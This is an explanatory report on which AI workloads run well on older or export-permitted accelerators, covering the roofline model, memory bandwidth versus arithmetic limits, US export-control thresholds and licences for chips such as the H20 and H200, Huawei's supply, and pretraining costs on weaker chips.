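# Which AI workloads can run on older or export-permitted accelerators

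## What limits an accelerator: arithmetic, memory, links and number formats

An AI accelerator is a chip built for the matrix arithmetic that takes up most of the time in training and running AI models. NVIDIA's graphics processing units (GPUs) are the most widely used. Google makes its own, the TPU, and Chinese companies such as Huawei and Iluvatar make others. US export rules limit which accelerators companies may sell to China, and NVIDIA has designed weaker models to comply. One of these, the H20, performs about a seventh as many operations per second as the H800, which NVIDIA sold to China earlier, but reads its memory somewhat faster. The H20 is therefore slower at jobs limited by arithmetic but can be faster at jobs limited by memory reads.

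Older chips and Chinese-made ones are also stronger in some areas than others, so a developer who cannot buy the newest hardware may lose a lot of performance on one kind of work and little on another. This suggests that a cutoff from leading-edge chips would slow the first, largest stage of training far more than the later training and everyday use of reasoning models. Whether that holds depends on what each job requires and what each chip can provide.

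### Tokens, parameters and the four jobs

A large language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and processes them using parameters (also called weights), the numbers set during training. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a recent model, Beam, with 501.3 billion parameters, trained on 23.8 trillion tokens. Beam is a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model, in which each token passes through only a few of many sub-networks, or experts, so each token uses only 23.4 billion parameters.

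Developers use accelerators for four main jobs. Pretraining is the first and usually the largest, and it teaches the model to predict text by training it on trillions of tokens. Reinforcement learning comes later, as part of post-training. The model generates answers or sequences of actions, called rollouts, and a program or a second model scores them. Developers then update the parameters to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Reflection AI generated over 100 million rollouts for Beam in four weeks, on about 10,500 NVIDIA GB300 chips. Distillation trains one model on the outputs of another, often to pass much of a large model's ability to a smaller one. Serving, or inference, means running the finished model for users.

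Serving and rollouts both have two phases. In prefill, the chip processes the whole prompt at once. In decode, it generates the reply one token at a time, and for each new token it rereads the KV cache, which stores intermediate results for the earlier tokens.

### What a chip can run short of

Specification sheets usually list arithmetic speed first. A FLOP is one operation on real numbers, and a chip's speed is given in FLOP per second (FLOP/s) or in trillions of FLOP per second (TFLOP/s). Training takes roughly six FLOP per active parameter per token, according to a rule of thumb in NVIDIA's *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026). By that rule, Beam's pretraining comes to about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. At full rated speed, a single H800 would need 107 years for that, and a single H20 about 715. A workload can still run on chips with less arithmetic speed, but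 it takes longer or needs more of them.

An accelerator has to fetch a model's parameters from high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips beside the processor, before it can compute with them. Memory bandwidth is the number of bytes the processor can read from those stacks each second. When a small model with 8 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, serves one user, the processor must read all 16 GB for every new token. An H20, which reads 4.0 terabytes a second, can therefore generate at most 250 tokens a second, and an H800, which reads 3.35, about 209. At 250 tokens a second, the arithmetic is one multiplication and one addition per parameter for each token, or 4 TFLOP/s, which is less than 3% of the H20's capacity. The survey *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) also concludes that sustained bandwidth, more than peak FLOP/s, determines how fast interactive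 services generate tokens.

Chipmakers have found bandwidth harder to increase than arithmetic speed. Ma and Patterson (2026) report in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* that NVIDIA's 64-bit FLOP/s grew 80-fold between 2012 and 2022 while bandwidth grew 17-fold, and they expect the gap to widen.

Memory capacity is a stricter limit, because a model that does not fit in memory cannot run. At two bytes each, Beam's parameters fill about 1,000 GB, which takes eleven H20s (96 GB each) or thirteen H800s (80 GB each), before counting any KV cache. Training needs much more memory, since the chips must also hold a gradient (the direction in which to adjust the parameter) and the optimizer's running statistics for every parameter, including those in experts that a given token does not use. As NVIDIA points out, each way around a memory shortage uses more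 of another resource. Spreading the model over more chips uses the links between them, recomputing intermediate results uses arithmetic, and moving data to the host computer uses the narrow connection to it.

Those links between chips are called the interconnect. Inside a server or rack, NVIDIA's NVLink carries hundreds of gigabytes a second or more per chip; between servers, bandwidth is about a tenth of that. MoE models strain the links especially, because a token and the experts it needs often sit on different chips, and the token's data has to travel there and back. According to NVIDIA, this exchange can take up to 60% of training time without optimization in models like DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese MoE model whose experts span several servers. Ma and Patterson argue that because decode sends small messages very often, the delay on each message matters more than bandwidth.

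All of these quantities depend on the number format, or precision, which is how many bits store each number. BF16 uses 16 bits, FP8 uses 8 and FP4 uses 4. Halving the bits halves the bytes that a chip has to store and move. If the chip has circuits for the narrower format, its arithmetic also speeds up. For example, NVIDIA rates its H200 chip at twice as many FLOP/s in FP8 as in BF16. But narrower formats increase rounding error, which can spoil a training run or degrade a model's answers.

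A chip without circuits for a low-precision number format can't use that format to calculate faster, but it can still get much of the memory saving. *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), a policy analysis from the Institute for Progress, describes the most relevant case. NVIDIA's Hopper generation, which includes the H20, H800 and H200, calculates in formats down to FP8, while the newer Blackwell generation also calculates in FP4. However, a Hopper chip can store a model's weights in FP4 and calculate in FP8. In FP4, Beam's parameters take up about 250 GB, which fits on three H20s. The older A100 has circuits for neither FP8 nor FP4, although it supports 8-bit integers.

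### The roofline model

A chip can read memory and do arithmetic at the same time, so the slower of the two sets the pace. Williams, Waterman and Patterson, in *Roofline*, a 2008 paper about ordinary processors, turned that observation into a simple model that engineers now apply to accelerators. Any task needs a certain number of operations and has to move a certain number of bytes, which gives two times:

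time for arithmetic = operations ÷ peak FLOP/s

time for memory = bytes ÷ memory bandwidth

With perfect overlap, the task takes the longer of the two. With no overlap it takes their sum, which is at most twice as long. Dividing the number of operations by the longer time gives the best speed the task can reach:

attainable FLOP/s = the smaller of (peak FLOP/s) and (memory bandwidth × arithmetic intensity)

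Arithmetic intensity is the number of operations a task performs divided by the bytes it moves to and from memory. On a chart of speed against intensity, the formula gives a line that rises and then goes flat. The bend is called the ridge point, and it falls at the intensity equal to the chip's peak FLOP/s divided by its memory bandwidth. Tasks to the left of it are memory-bound, so more FLOP/s won't speed them up, and tasks to the right are compute-bound, so more bandwidth won't help.

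Williams and colleagues illustrated this with two AMD processors that used the same memory. The newer one had slightly more than four times the peak arithmetic rate of the older, which moved the ridge point from 1.0 to 4.4 FLOP per byte. A program with an intensity below 1 FLOP per byte could not run any faster on the newer processor.

*All About Rooflines*, a chapter of Google DeepMind's online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, calculates the intensity of a language model's basic step, which multiplies a batch of B tokens, each a list of D numbers, by a D × F matrix of weights. In BF16, the chip performs 2BDF operations and moves 2BD + 2DF + 2BF bytes. B is usually much smaller than D and F, so the weights (2DF) account for nearly all the traffic. The intensity, in operations per byte, is therefore roughly B, the number of tokens the chip processes together.

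This explains the single-user case above, because decoding one token at a time gives an intensity of about 1, far below any accelerator's ridge point. Prefill of a thousand-token prompt gives several hundred. An operator can raise the intensity of decode by batching many users together, so that one read of the weights serves all of them. However, each user has a separate KV cache, so a larger batch does not reduce cache reads per token. In an MoE model, each expert also receives only its share of the batch, so each read of its weights serves fewer tokens.

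Moving weights, data and arithmetic from 16 bits to 8 barely changes the batch needed to reach the ridge point, because the number of bytes halves while the peak speed doubles. For one of Google's TPUs, How To Scale Your Model gives a batch of 240 tokens at 16 bits and 243 at 8. If only the weights go to 8 bits and the arithmetic stays in BF16, the batch needed falls to 120.

### Published figures for eight chips

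The table below gives peak BF16 speeds for dense matrices. NVIDIA's headline numbers are often twice as high because they are for sparse matrices, in which a regular pattern of zeros lets the chip skip half the work. In those cases the table gives half the headline number. The H20 and H800 figures come from *RollArt* (Gao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). Those for two Chinese chips, Iluvatar's BI-V150 and the A910X, come from *Reshaping Rollout Workloads for Asynchronous RL Post-Training on Heterogeneous Accelerators* (Li, Nie and colleagues, 2026). The rest come from NVIDIA's A100 datasheet, H200 page, GB300 rack specifications (the totals divided by 72 chips) and Vera Rubin specifications. The GB300 is a current Blackwell chip, and Rubin is the generation after it.

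| Chip | BF16 arithmetic (TFLOP/s) | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | Memory (GB) | Chip-to-chip link (GB/s) | Ridge point (FLOP per byte) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BI-V150 | 96 | 0.80 | 32 | 64 | 120 |
| A910X | 313 | 1.94 | 64 | 392 | 162 |
| A100 (80 GB) | 312 | 2.04 | 80 | 600 | 153 |
| H20 | 148 | 4.0 | 96 | 900 | 37 |
| H800 | 989 | 3.35 | 80 | 400 | 295 |
| H200 | 989 | 4.8 | 141 | 900 | 206 |
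| GB300 | 2,500 | 8.0 | 288 | 1,800 | 313 |
| Rubin | 4,000 | 19.2 | 288 | 3,000 | 208 |

The H20's ridge point is 37, while every other chip's is 120 or more, because NVIDIA set the H20's arithmetic throughput right at the US limits on performance and performance density. *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2023) reported this design choice before the chip went into mass production. The H20 has 6% of a GB300's arithmetic throughput and half its bandwidth. The A100 has a milder imbalance, with an eighth of the GB300's arithmetic throughput and a quarter of its bandwidth. An old chip therefore falls behind faster on compute-bound work than on memory-bound work.

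Rubin is an apparent exception to the pattern because its ridge point is lower than the GB300's, but most of its arithmetic throughput is in narrower formats. NVIDIA rates the chip at 17,500 TFLOP/s for training in FP8 and 35,000 in FP4. A developer who can train in those formats gets far more throughput from a Rubin than the BF16 column shows, while a developer with Hopper chips can use FP8 but not FP4.

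The same division works for links. An H800 can perform about 2,470 FLOP in the time its NVLink takes to carry one byte, while an H20 can perform only 164. When a job spans several chips in one server, the H800 is therefore much more likely than the H20 to wait for data from the other chips.

Price also matters, at least for a buyer who can add chips freely. Li and colleagues give hourly costs of $0.22 for the BI-V150, $0.67 for the A910X and $2.00 for the H800. At those prices, a dollar an hour buys between 436 and 495 TFLOP/s of BF16 arithmetic on all three, but more than twice as much bandwidth on the BI-V150 as on the H800. Gao and colleagues put the cost of an H800 at 2.85 times that of an H20, so for the same money H20s supply 43% of the H800's arithmetic and 3.4 times its bandwidth. These comparisons overstate the value of the weaker chips when a job has to run across many of them at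 once, because every extra chip adds traffic on the links.

### One task, two rankings

Suppose a task needs 10¹⁷ operations and has an intensity of 20 FLOP per byte. The H20's memory bandwidth of 4.0 TB/s can support 4.0 × 20 = 80 TFLOP/s, which is below the chip's peak of 148 TFLOP/s, so the task takes 1,250 seconds. The H800's bandwidth of 3.35 TB/s can support only 67 TFLOP/s, so the task takes 1,493 seconds and more than nine-tenths of the chip's arithmetic capacity goes unused.

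At 500 FLOP per byte, memory can supply data faster than either chip can process it, so both run at their peak speeds, 148 TFLOP/s for the H20 and 989 TFLOP/s for the H800. The H20 now takes 676 seconds and the H800 takes 101.

The H20 and H800 perform equally at an arithmetic intensity of about 44. Below that, the H20 is at most 19% faster, and above it, the H800's lead grows to a factor of 6.7. The H20 compares better at equal cost. Gao and colleagues tested this by generating rollouts from an 8-billion-parameter model on six H20s and on two H800s. On FrozenLake, a game with many turns in which the model keeps rereading a growing history, the work was mostly prefill, and the H800s took between 0.53 and 0.98 of the H20s' time, depending on batch size. GEM-Math has few turns and long chains of reasoning, so the work was mostly decode, and the H20s took between 0.49 and 0.79 of the H800s'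 time.

The ranking did reverse, but by less than the specifications imply. Based on those, the H800s should have needed 45% of the H20s' time on purely compute-bound work, and the H20s should have needed 28% of the H800s' time on purely memory-bound work. Real rollouts mix the two kinds of work, and neither group of chips reaches its peak performance.

### Model FLOPs utilization

How close a run comes to a chip's peak arithmetic has its own measure, model FLOPs utilization (MFU). *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* (2026) defines it for training as:

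MFU = tokens per second × FLOP required per token ÷ peak FLOP/s

The middle term includes only the operations that the model's design requires. It excludes the extra operations from recomputing intermediate results to save memory.

NVIDIA reports 1,233 TFLOP/s per chip when training DeepSeek-V3 on GB300s. The model has 37 billion active parameters, so training on a token takes about 222 billion FLOP and each chip processes about 5,500 tokens a second. The 1,233 TFLOP/s is 49% of the GB300's dense peak in BF16 but 25% of its peak in FP8, so a model FLOP utilization (MFU) figure is hard to interpret without knowing which peak it uses.

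Some of the shortfall is unavoidable. How To Scale Your Model estimates that NVIDIA's H100 and B200 usually reach only 80–85% of their rated peak. MoE models lose more, because their many small experts produce matrix multiplications too small to fill the chip, and because experts that receive more tokens hold up the rest. In NVIDIA's measurements, matrix multiplication took about 70% of the running time for Llama 3 405B, which uses every parameter for every token, and under 50% for DeepSeek-V3, an MoE model.

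MFU also drops when a task is memory-bound, even if the chip is always busy. In the example at 20 FLOP per byte, an H800 cannot exceed an MFU of 7% however good the software, while an H20 can reach 54%, yet the H20 is only 19% faster. MFU is a poor guide to which chip will finish sooner when their ridge points differ this much.

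## Which chips are older, export-permitted or made in China

Weaker accelerators are weak for different reasons. NVIDIA's A100 and H100 and AMD's MI250X are old. Each was among the best chips available when it came out, but newer ones have since passed it. NVIDIA deliberately weakened the H800 and H20 to fit US export rules, reducing only what the rule in force at the time measured. Huawei's Ascend 910C and its planned successors, the 950PR and 950DT, are limited by the factories and memory available to Huawei.

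The H200 counts as both older and export-permitted. It is a full-strength chip from NVIDIA's previous generation, and since January 2026 exporters have had a realistic chance of getting a licence to sell it to China.

### Older chips already in use

An H100 has 40% of the BF16 arithmetic speed of a current GB300, 42% of its memory bandwidth and half its link speed. It is therefore weaker by about the same proportion on everything except narrow number formats, and no workload suits it unusually well or badly. The MI250X and A100 are more uneven. The MI250X has 15% of the GB300's arithmetic speed but 40% of its memory bandwidth.

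The AI industry still ran much of its most demanding work on Hopper chips a year ago. In December 2025, IFP found that 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly documented GPU clusters relied mainly on them. In June 2025, xAI's Colossus, one of the largest clusters, had 200,000 Hopper chips (150,000 H100s and 50,000 H200s) and 30,000 newer GB200s. IFP estimated that developers had used recent chip generations for frontier training for about four years on average. At that average, the H100, released in 2022, would stay in frontier training until about now.

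NVIDIA also kept making Hopper chips after Blackwell arrived. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, put 2025 output at four to five million AI chips. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire's analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, cites reporting that a fifth of these were Hoppers, or 800,000 to a million chips. A developer outside China who lost access to new chips would start with a large stock of older ones.

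### How US rules score a chip

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that writes US export rules, scores a chip's arithmetic by its total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits per number

The H20 performs 148 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores 148 × 16 = 2,368. The H800 scores 989 × 16 = 15,824. Multiplying by the number of bits keeps the score about the same when a chip uses a narrower format. In FP8, for example, a Hopper chip does twice as many operations on numbers half as long, so its score doesn't change.

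A second measure, performance density, is TPP divided by the area of the processor die in square millimetres. In the Federal Register's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), BIS rewrote the control-list entry for AI chips, 3A090, as two paragraphs, .a and .b. Export Compliance Daily sets out the thresholds, and Mondaq gives the same values for paragraph .a. A chip needs a licence if it meets the thresholds in any row of this table.

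| Paragraph | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | any |
| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b | 2,400 to below 4,800 | 1.6 to below 5.92 |
| 3A090.b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to below 5.92 |

The H800 scores more than three times the 4,800 limit. The H20 scores 32 points below 2,400, but because it is above 1,600, its density must also stay under 3.2, which requires a die larger than 740 mm². The H20 meets this condition because it is a cut-down H200 and keeps that chip's large die. With the same score on a 400 mm² die, it would have a density of 5.92 and fall under paragraph .a.

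The rules penalise small chips because, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie, BIS wanted to stop sellers from replacing one restricted chip with several smaller ones of the same combined power. A buyer can still match an H800's arithmetic throughput with seven H20s, but NVIDIA has to use seven large dies to supply it.

The next table applies the TPP formula to chips from each group. The figures for the MI250X, H100 and Ascend chips come from *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025), published by the research group Epoch AI.

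| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | Chip-to-chip link (GB/s) | Ridge point (FLOP per byte) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 2.04 | 600 | 153 |
| MI250X | 6,128 | 3.2 | 800 | 120 |
| H100 | 15,824 | 3.35 | 900 | 295 |
| H800 | 15,824 | 3.35 | 400 | 295 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 4.0 | 900 | 37 |
| H200 | 15,824 | 4.8 | 900 | 206 |
| Ascend 910B | 6,016 | 1.6 | 392 | 235 |
| Ascend 910C | 12,032 | 3.2 | 540 | 235 |

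The H20 has a very low ridge point, which the older and Chinese chips don't share, so a job that runs well on H20s won't necessarily run well on an A100 or an Ascend.

### How each rule shaped the next chip

The first export controls, in October 2022, covered chips at least as capable as the A100. They applied only to chips that were fast in both arithmetic and links to other chips, so NVIDIA could comply by reducing either speed, and it chose to slow the links. The H800 has the same arithmetic speed and memory bandwidth as the H100, but its NVLink runs at 400 GB/s instead of 900 GB/s. The two should perform alike on a job that fits on a single chip.

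BIS closed that route a year later. According to the National Law Review, the October 2023 rule, which took effect that November, dropped link speed as a test and kept only arithmetic performance and performance density. BIS said it made the change because chips below the old limits were still useful for training.

For its next design, the H20, NVIDIA reduced arithmetic speed, which the new rule measured. The H20's links run at the full 900 GB/s. It has more memory than an H100 and more memory bandwidth, which neither rule limited.

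Blablová and Rahman cite estimates that companies legally delivered about a million NVIDIA GPUs to China in 2024, while Huawei reportedly made 200,000 Ascend 910Bs that year. They describe most of the NVIDIA chips as H800s and H20s. The 2023 rule had already stopped new H800 sales, so the 2024 deliveries were probably mostly H20s, and the H800s probably arrived earlier. Smugglers likely also brought in tens of thousands of stronger chips.

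### Licences for the H20 and H200

In April 2025 the Commerce Department began requiring a licence for the H20, which froze orders from companies including ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent. The chip was below every threshold in the 2023 rule, so the department used different criteria. NVIDIA told investors that the requirement covered the H20 and any other chip that matched its memory bandwidth, its link bandwidth or a combination of the two. This brought memory bandwidth into the controls, though its inclusion is disputed.

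NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang lobbied President Trump against the licence requirement, warning that it would cost the company $5.5 billion. In July NVIDIA announced that it would receive licences and resume H20 sales. Chinese regulators then banned imports of the chip.

On December 8, 2025, Trump announced that the US would allow sales of the much stronger H200. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect on January 15. BIS used to presume that it would deny export license applications for such chips, but it now judges each application on its merits if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and total memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s. The H200 qualifies, with a TPP of 15,824 and a bandwidth of 4,800 GB/s. AMD's MI300X would have a TPP of 20,912, just under the limit. A GB300 exceeds both limits, with a TPP of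 at least 40,000 and a bandwidth of 8,000 GB/s.

The policy has several other conditions:

- The chip must already have been on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule.
- Shipments to China and Macau may not exceed half of the number shipped to US customers.
- The exporter must show that the sales will not delay US orders or take factory capacity from them.
- An independent US laboratory must test samples from each shipment.
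- The buyer must screen its own remote users.

The cap would rule out a chip that NVIDIA sold only in China, since it limits sales there to half of the chip's US sales, which would be zero. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so the testing requirement forces the chips to enter the United States on their way to China. *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) notes that they would presumably incur a 25% tariff when they do.

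The Commerce Department had approved about ten Chinese buyers for Nvidia's H200, but Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress in July that very few of the chips had shipped (Quaggin 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). McGuire's forecast of what H200 sales might do for China had assumed three million chips in 2026.

Sales picked up in the autumn. According to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report, NVIDIA sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter that ended on October 25. That is about 2% of the $107.6 billion in data centre revenue that NVIDIA reported for the quarter. Several large Chinese internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s. About 600,000 more remained in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports.

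The Hong Kong figure is hard to reconcile with NVIDIA's sales. The quarter's revenue of $2.4 billion would come to $4,000 per chip for 600,000 chips, while the H100 originally sold for about $44,000. If the stockpile is that large, that revenue can account for only a small part of it.

On November 17, Colette Kress, then NVIDIA's interim chief executive, said the company had stopped shipping licensed Hopper products to China and had left them out of its sales forecast. CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips* (2026) also reported the halt. Kress gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent.

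Beijing's decisions matter here as much as Washington's. After banning imports of the H20, Beijing also restricted the better H200, which suggests that it was willing to accept a shortage in order to build up its own suppliers. McGuire had argued that the H20 ban was almost certainly a negotiating tactic to win access to better chips. IFP had explained the ban as a way to build up Chinese suppliers, although it too expected Chinese companies to buy H200s in volume.

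### Chinese companies' use of chips abroad

Chinese companies can also use accelerators outside China by renting computing time from a foreign data centre that owns the chips. They cannot simply buy the chips there, because guidance from May 2026 confirmed that sales to companies with headquarters in China need a licence anywhere in the world (Hogan Lovells, *BIS’s new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports*).

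*Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), requires a seller to have a licence from November 19, 2026 if it knows that advanced chips are going to a data centre, in any country, that will supply a significant amount of computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China. The same applies when a data centre takes on such customers later. Data centres that were already serving them have 90 days to obtain a licence or face export restrictions. BIS exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops and social media.

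Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold at a combined TPP of 12 million across linked data centres. That is about 758 H200s, or 300 GB300s (slightly more than four racks) if the GB300s are scored on BF16 arithmetic. Reflection AI used 35 times as many GB300s for Beam's reinforcement learning. Because the threshold measures only arithmetic, an H200 counts the same as an H100, although it reads memory 43% faster.

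The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion, unless the recipient belongs to a US company. BIS will consider applications case by case rather than ban renting outright, so the rule's effect depends on how many it approves.

### Chinese chips and their supply

The Ascend 910C is rated at 76% of an H100's arithmetic throughput and 96% of its memory bandwidth. McGuire cites tests by the Chinese developer DeepSeek in which it reached only about 60% of the H100's performance, as do Blablová and Rahman. Blablová and Rahman convert this to 593 TFLOP/s by taking 60% of the H100's rated peak. But they also report that H100s reach only 700 to 750 TFLOP/s in practice, and 60% of that is 420 to 450 TFLOP/s.

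The 910C is also weak in its links to other chips. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 system connects 384 of the chips through a custom network, which Blablová and Rahman put at less than half of NVLink's bandwidth. Without that network, the chip depends on a standard 64 GB/s connection.

According to McGuire's reading of Huawei's roadmap, the 950PR and 950DT, scheduled for 2026, have lower TPPs than the 910C. McGuire suggests that SMIC, the leading Chinese chip manufacturer, may be struggling to make powerful chips in quantity, and that most or even all of the 910B and 910C dies may have come from TSMC. TSMC made between two and three million Ascend dies in violation of US controls, for customers that concealed Huawei's involvement. A lower TPP does not by itself prove a manufacturing problem, since a designer can give up arithmetic performance for other features. But Huawei did not plan to exceed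 the H200 until the Ascend 960, scheduled for the end of 2027.

SMIC cannot buy the most advanced chipmaking machines, and its best process is at the 7-nanometre node, which NVIDIA last used for the A100 in 2020. Blablová and Rahman report that fewer than half of the chips SMIC makes with this process work, compared with 90% at TSMC.

In 2025, at least, memory limited Huawei's chip output more than the supply of dies did. McGuire cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that Huawei could obtain up to 1.5 million dies that year but finish only 200,000 to 300,000 chips, because it lacked enough high-bandwidth memory. The US restricted exports of that memory in December 2024. Other estimates of China's or Huawei's 2025 output range from 200,000 chips (the Commerce Department) to 400,000 (people familiar with Huawei's plans).

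For 2026, McGuire assumed one million Huawei chips in a middle case and two million in a high one. Even in the high case, Huawei would have only about 4% of NVIDIA's total computing power for the year. McGuire favors keeping export controls, and a forecast that Huawei will stay far behind supports that position. But the high case is already twice the top public estimate for 2025, so Huawei would have to beat expectations by a very wide margin to narrow the gap substantially.

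### Three kinds of cutoff

"Losing access to leading-edge chips" can mean several things, and each leaves a developer short of something different.

Under a weaker-chips cutoff, developers can still buy new accelerators, but only those below a legal limit. Chinese companies were in this position from late 2023 until April 2025, while the H20 was freely available. They could make up for slow chips by buying more of them, but this cost more money, used more electricity and increased traffic between chips. The workloads most affected depend on what the rule measures. The 2022 rule mainly hurt work that spans many chips, and the 2023 rule mainly hurt work that needs a lot of arithmetic.

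In a complete cutoff, no new accelerators arrive. A total embargo could cause this, and so could a war or disaster that stopped production in Taiwan. The existing stock then shrinks as chips fail. Developers keep strong hardware for a while, but they can no longer expand one activity without cutting another. For example, an H100 may work well for serving users, but while it does that it is unavailable for pretraining.

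In an older-factory cutoff, new chips come only from plants that are several generations behind. Huawei already works under these conditions, and companies elsewhere would too if they lost access to TSMC's newest production lines but kept access to older ones. The supply can grow, but each chip needs more silicon and power for the same work. A company that could still buy high-bandwidth memory could pair it with older-process dies to make chips that, like the H20, favour memory-bound jobs. Huawei could not do this at scale in 2025 because it had more dies than memory to attach to them.

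## Pretraining large models on weaker chips

A developer cut off from new leading-edge chips can still run its existing models, but to build a stronger base model, it must do another pretraining run on the chips still available to it. Pretraining consists largely of big matrix multiplications, which an H20 does slowly.

### One training step

A pretraining run repeats the same step many thousands of times. In the forward pass, the chips run a batch of text through the model, which predicts the next token at every position. They store each layer's intermediate results, called activations, and compute the loss, which measures how far the predictions were from the real text. In the backward pass, they work from the last layer to the first and calculate a gradient for every parameter. Each chip has processed only part of the batch, so the chips exchange their gradients and average them. Finally,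 an optimizer, usually a version of the Adam algorithm, combines the average with its running statistics and adjusts the parameters.

In the forward pass, each active parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, or 2 FLOP. The backward pass costs twice as much. As How To Scale Your Model's *How to Parallelize a Transformer for Training* sets out, every matrix multiplication in the forward pass leads to two in the backward pass, one for the gradient of the weights and one for the gradient that the previous layer needs. That adds 4 FLOP, for the total of six in the rule of thumb:

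training FLOP ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

The rule leaves out attention's comparisons between each token and earlier ones, which take a small share of the arithmetic in large models unless the texts are very long. It also leaves out the optimizer, which does only a few operations per parameter per step, however many tokens the batch holds.

The optimizer takes up a lot of memory. *Scalable Pretraining of Large Mixture of Experts Language Models* (Vooturi, Kalamkar and colleagues, 2026) counts at least 16 bytes per parameter: 2 for the weight, 2 for the gradient, 4 for a more precise copy of the weight and 8 for the optimizer's statistics. At that rate, DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion parameters, needs about 10.7 terabytes before counting activations. That would fill the memory of 112 H20s or 135 H800s, so the H20 has a small advantage, at least in memory.

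### Why large batches make pretraining arithmetic-bound

Arithmetic intensity is roughly the number of tokens a chip processes together. That number is low during decode, but in pretraining the whole text already exists, so a chip can process thousands of tokens at once.

Vooturi and colleagues at Intel used batches of 6.3 million tokens on 3,072 processors, or about 2,050 tokens per processor. The eight chips compared earlier all have ridge points of 313 or lower, so arithmetic would limit all of them at that batch size.

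MoE models come closer to being limited by memory bandwidth. One of Intel's models had 64 experts and sent each token to eight of them, so an expert on one processor received about 256 tokens on average. That is below the H800's ridge point of 295 but about seven times the H20's 37. Memory bandwidth might therefore limit an H800 while it runs those experts. An H20 would still be limited by its arithmetic speed, and its high memory bandwidth would go mostly unused.

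### How chips divide the work

Developers combine several ways of splitting a run, and each puts different traffic on the links.

| Method | What each chip holds | What the chips send |
|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism | The whole model and part of the batch | Gradients, once per step |
| Fully sharded data parallelism | A slice of every layer and part of the batch | Weights just before each use, then gradients |
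| Tensor parallelism | A slice of every large matrix | Activations before and after each block of layers |
| Pipeline parallelism | A few consecutive layers | Activations, to the chip with the next layers |
| Expert parallelism | Some of the experts | Each token's data, to its experts and back |

Under data parallelism, the time for arithmetic grows with the number of tokens per chip, while the time to exchange gradients depends only on the size of the model. How To Scale Your Model derives the point at which the links stop holding up the chips:

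tokens per chip > peak FLOP/s ÷ link bandwidth

On one of Google's TPUs, this comes to 2,550 tokens per chip over one set of links, or 850 over three. A batch of 16 million tokens could keep about 18,800 TPUs busy. At 50% MFU, they would train Meta's Llama 3 70B on 15 trillion tokens in about 17 days. With more chips, each would get too few tokens and spend time waiting. Enlarging the batch helps only up to a point, because the benefit of each extra token shrinks and training can become unstable.

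A slower chip needs fewer tokens to keep it computing during the gradient exchange. Suppose a developer replaces each H800 with 6.7 H20s, which together have the same arithmetic speed, and gives every H20 the same network connection as the H800 had. Each H20 then needs only 1/6.7 as many tokens as the H800 did, and that is how many it receives. In principle the gradient exchange adds no more time to the run than before, although the developer has to buy 6.7 times as many network connections.

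Tensor parallelism's communication is harder to overlap with computation, because a chip can't start on the next block until the activations arrive, so developers usually keep it inside a server. The H20 does well here because its ratio of NVLink bandwidth to arithmetic speed is 15 times the H800's.

Pipeline parallelism sends little data but leaves chips idle at the start and end of each step, while the first pieces of the batch (micro-batches) work their way through the layers and the last ones drain out. In a conventional schedule, the idle share is:

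(stages − 1) ÷ (stages − 1 + micro-batches)

With 16 stages and 60 micro-batches, it is 20%.

### From H800s to H20s

DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives enough detail to work out how much chip time a large run would need on a weaker chip. DeepSeek pretrained the model, which has 37 billion active parameters, on 14.8 trillion tokens using 2,048 H800s. Pretraining took 2.664 million chip-hours, or 1,301 hours (54 days) on each chip.

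The rule of thumb gives the amount of arithmetic:

6 × 37 × 10⁹ × 14.8 × 10¹² ≈ 3.29 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Dividing the training compute by 2.664 million GPU-hours gives 343 TFLOP/s per chip. The H800's BF16 peak is 989 TFLOP/s, so model FLOP utilization (MFU) was about 35% of that peak. DeepSeek did most of the matrix multiplications in FP8, however, and MFU measured against the FP8 peak was 17%.

An H20 peaks at 148 TFLOP/s in BF16, compared with 989 for an H800. Both chips double their speed in FP8, so the H800 is 6.7 times as fast in either format. At the same utilization, DeepSeek's run would take 17.8 million H20-hours, which is about a year on 2,048 H20s or the same 54 days on about 13,700.

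The same calculation works for a larger run of 10²⁶ FLOP, about 30 times DeepSeek-V3's.

| Run | Chips | Days at 35% of BF16 peak |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2,048 H800s | 54 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2,048 H20s | 362 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 13,700 H20s | 54 |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 100,000 H800s | 34 |
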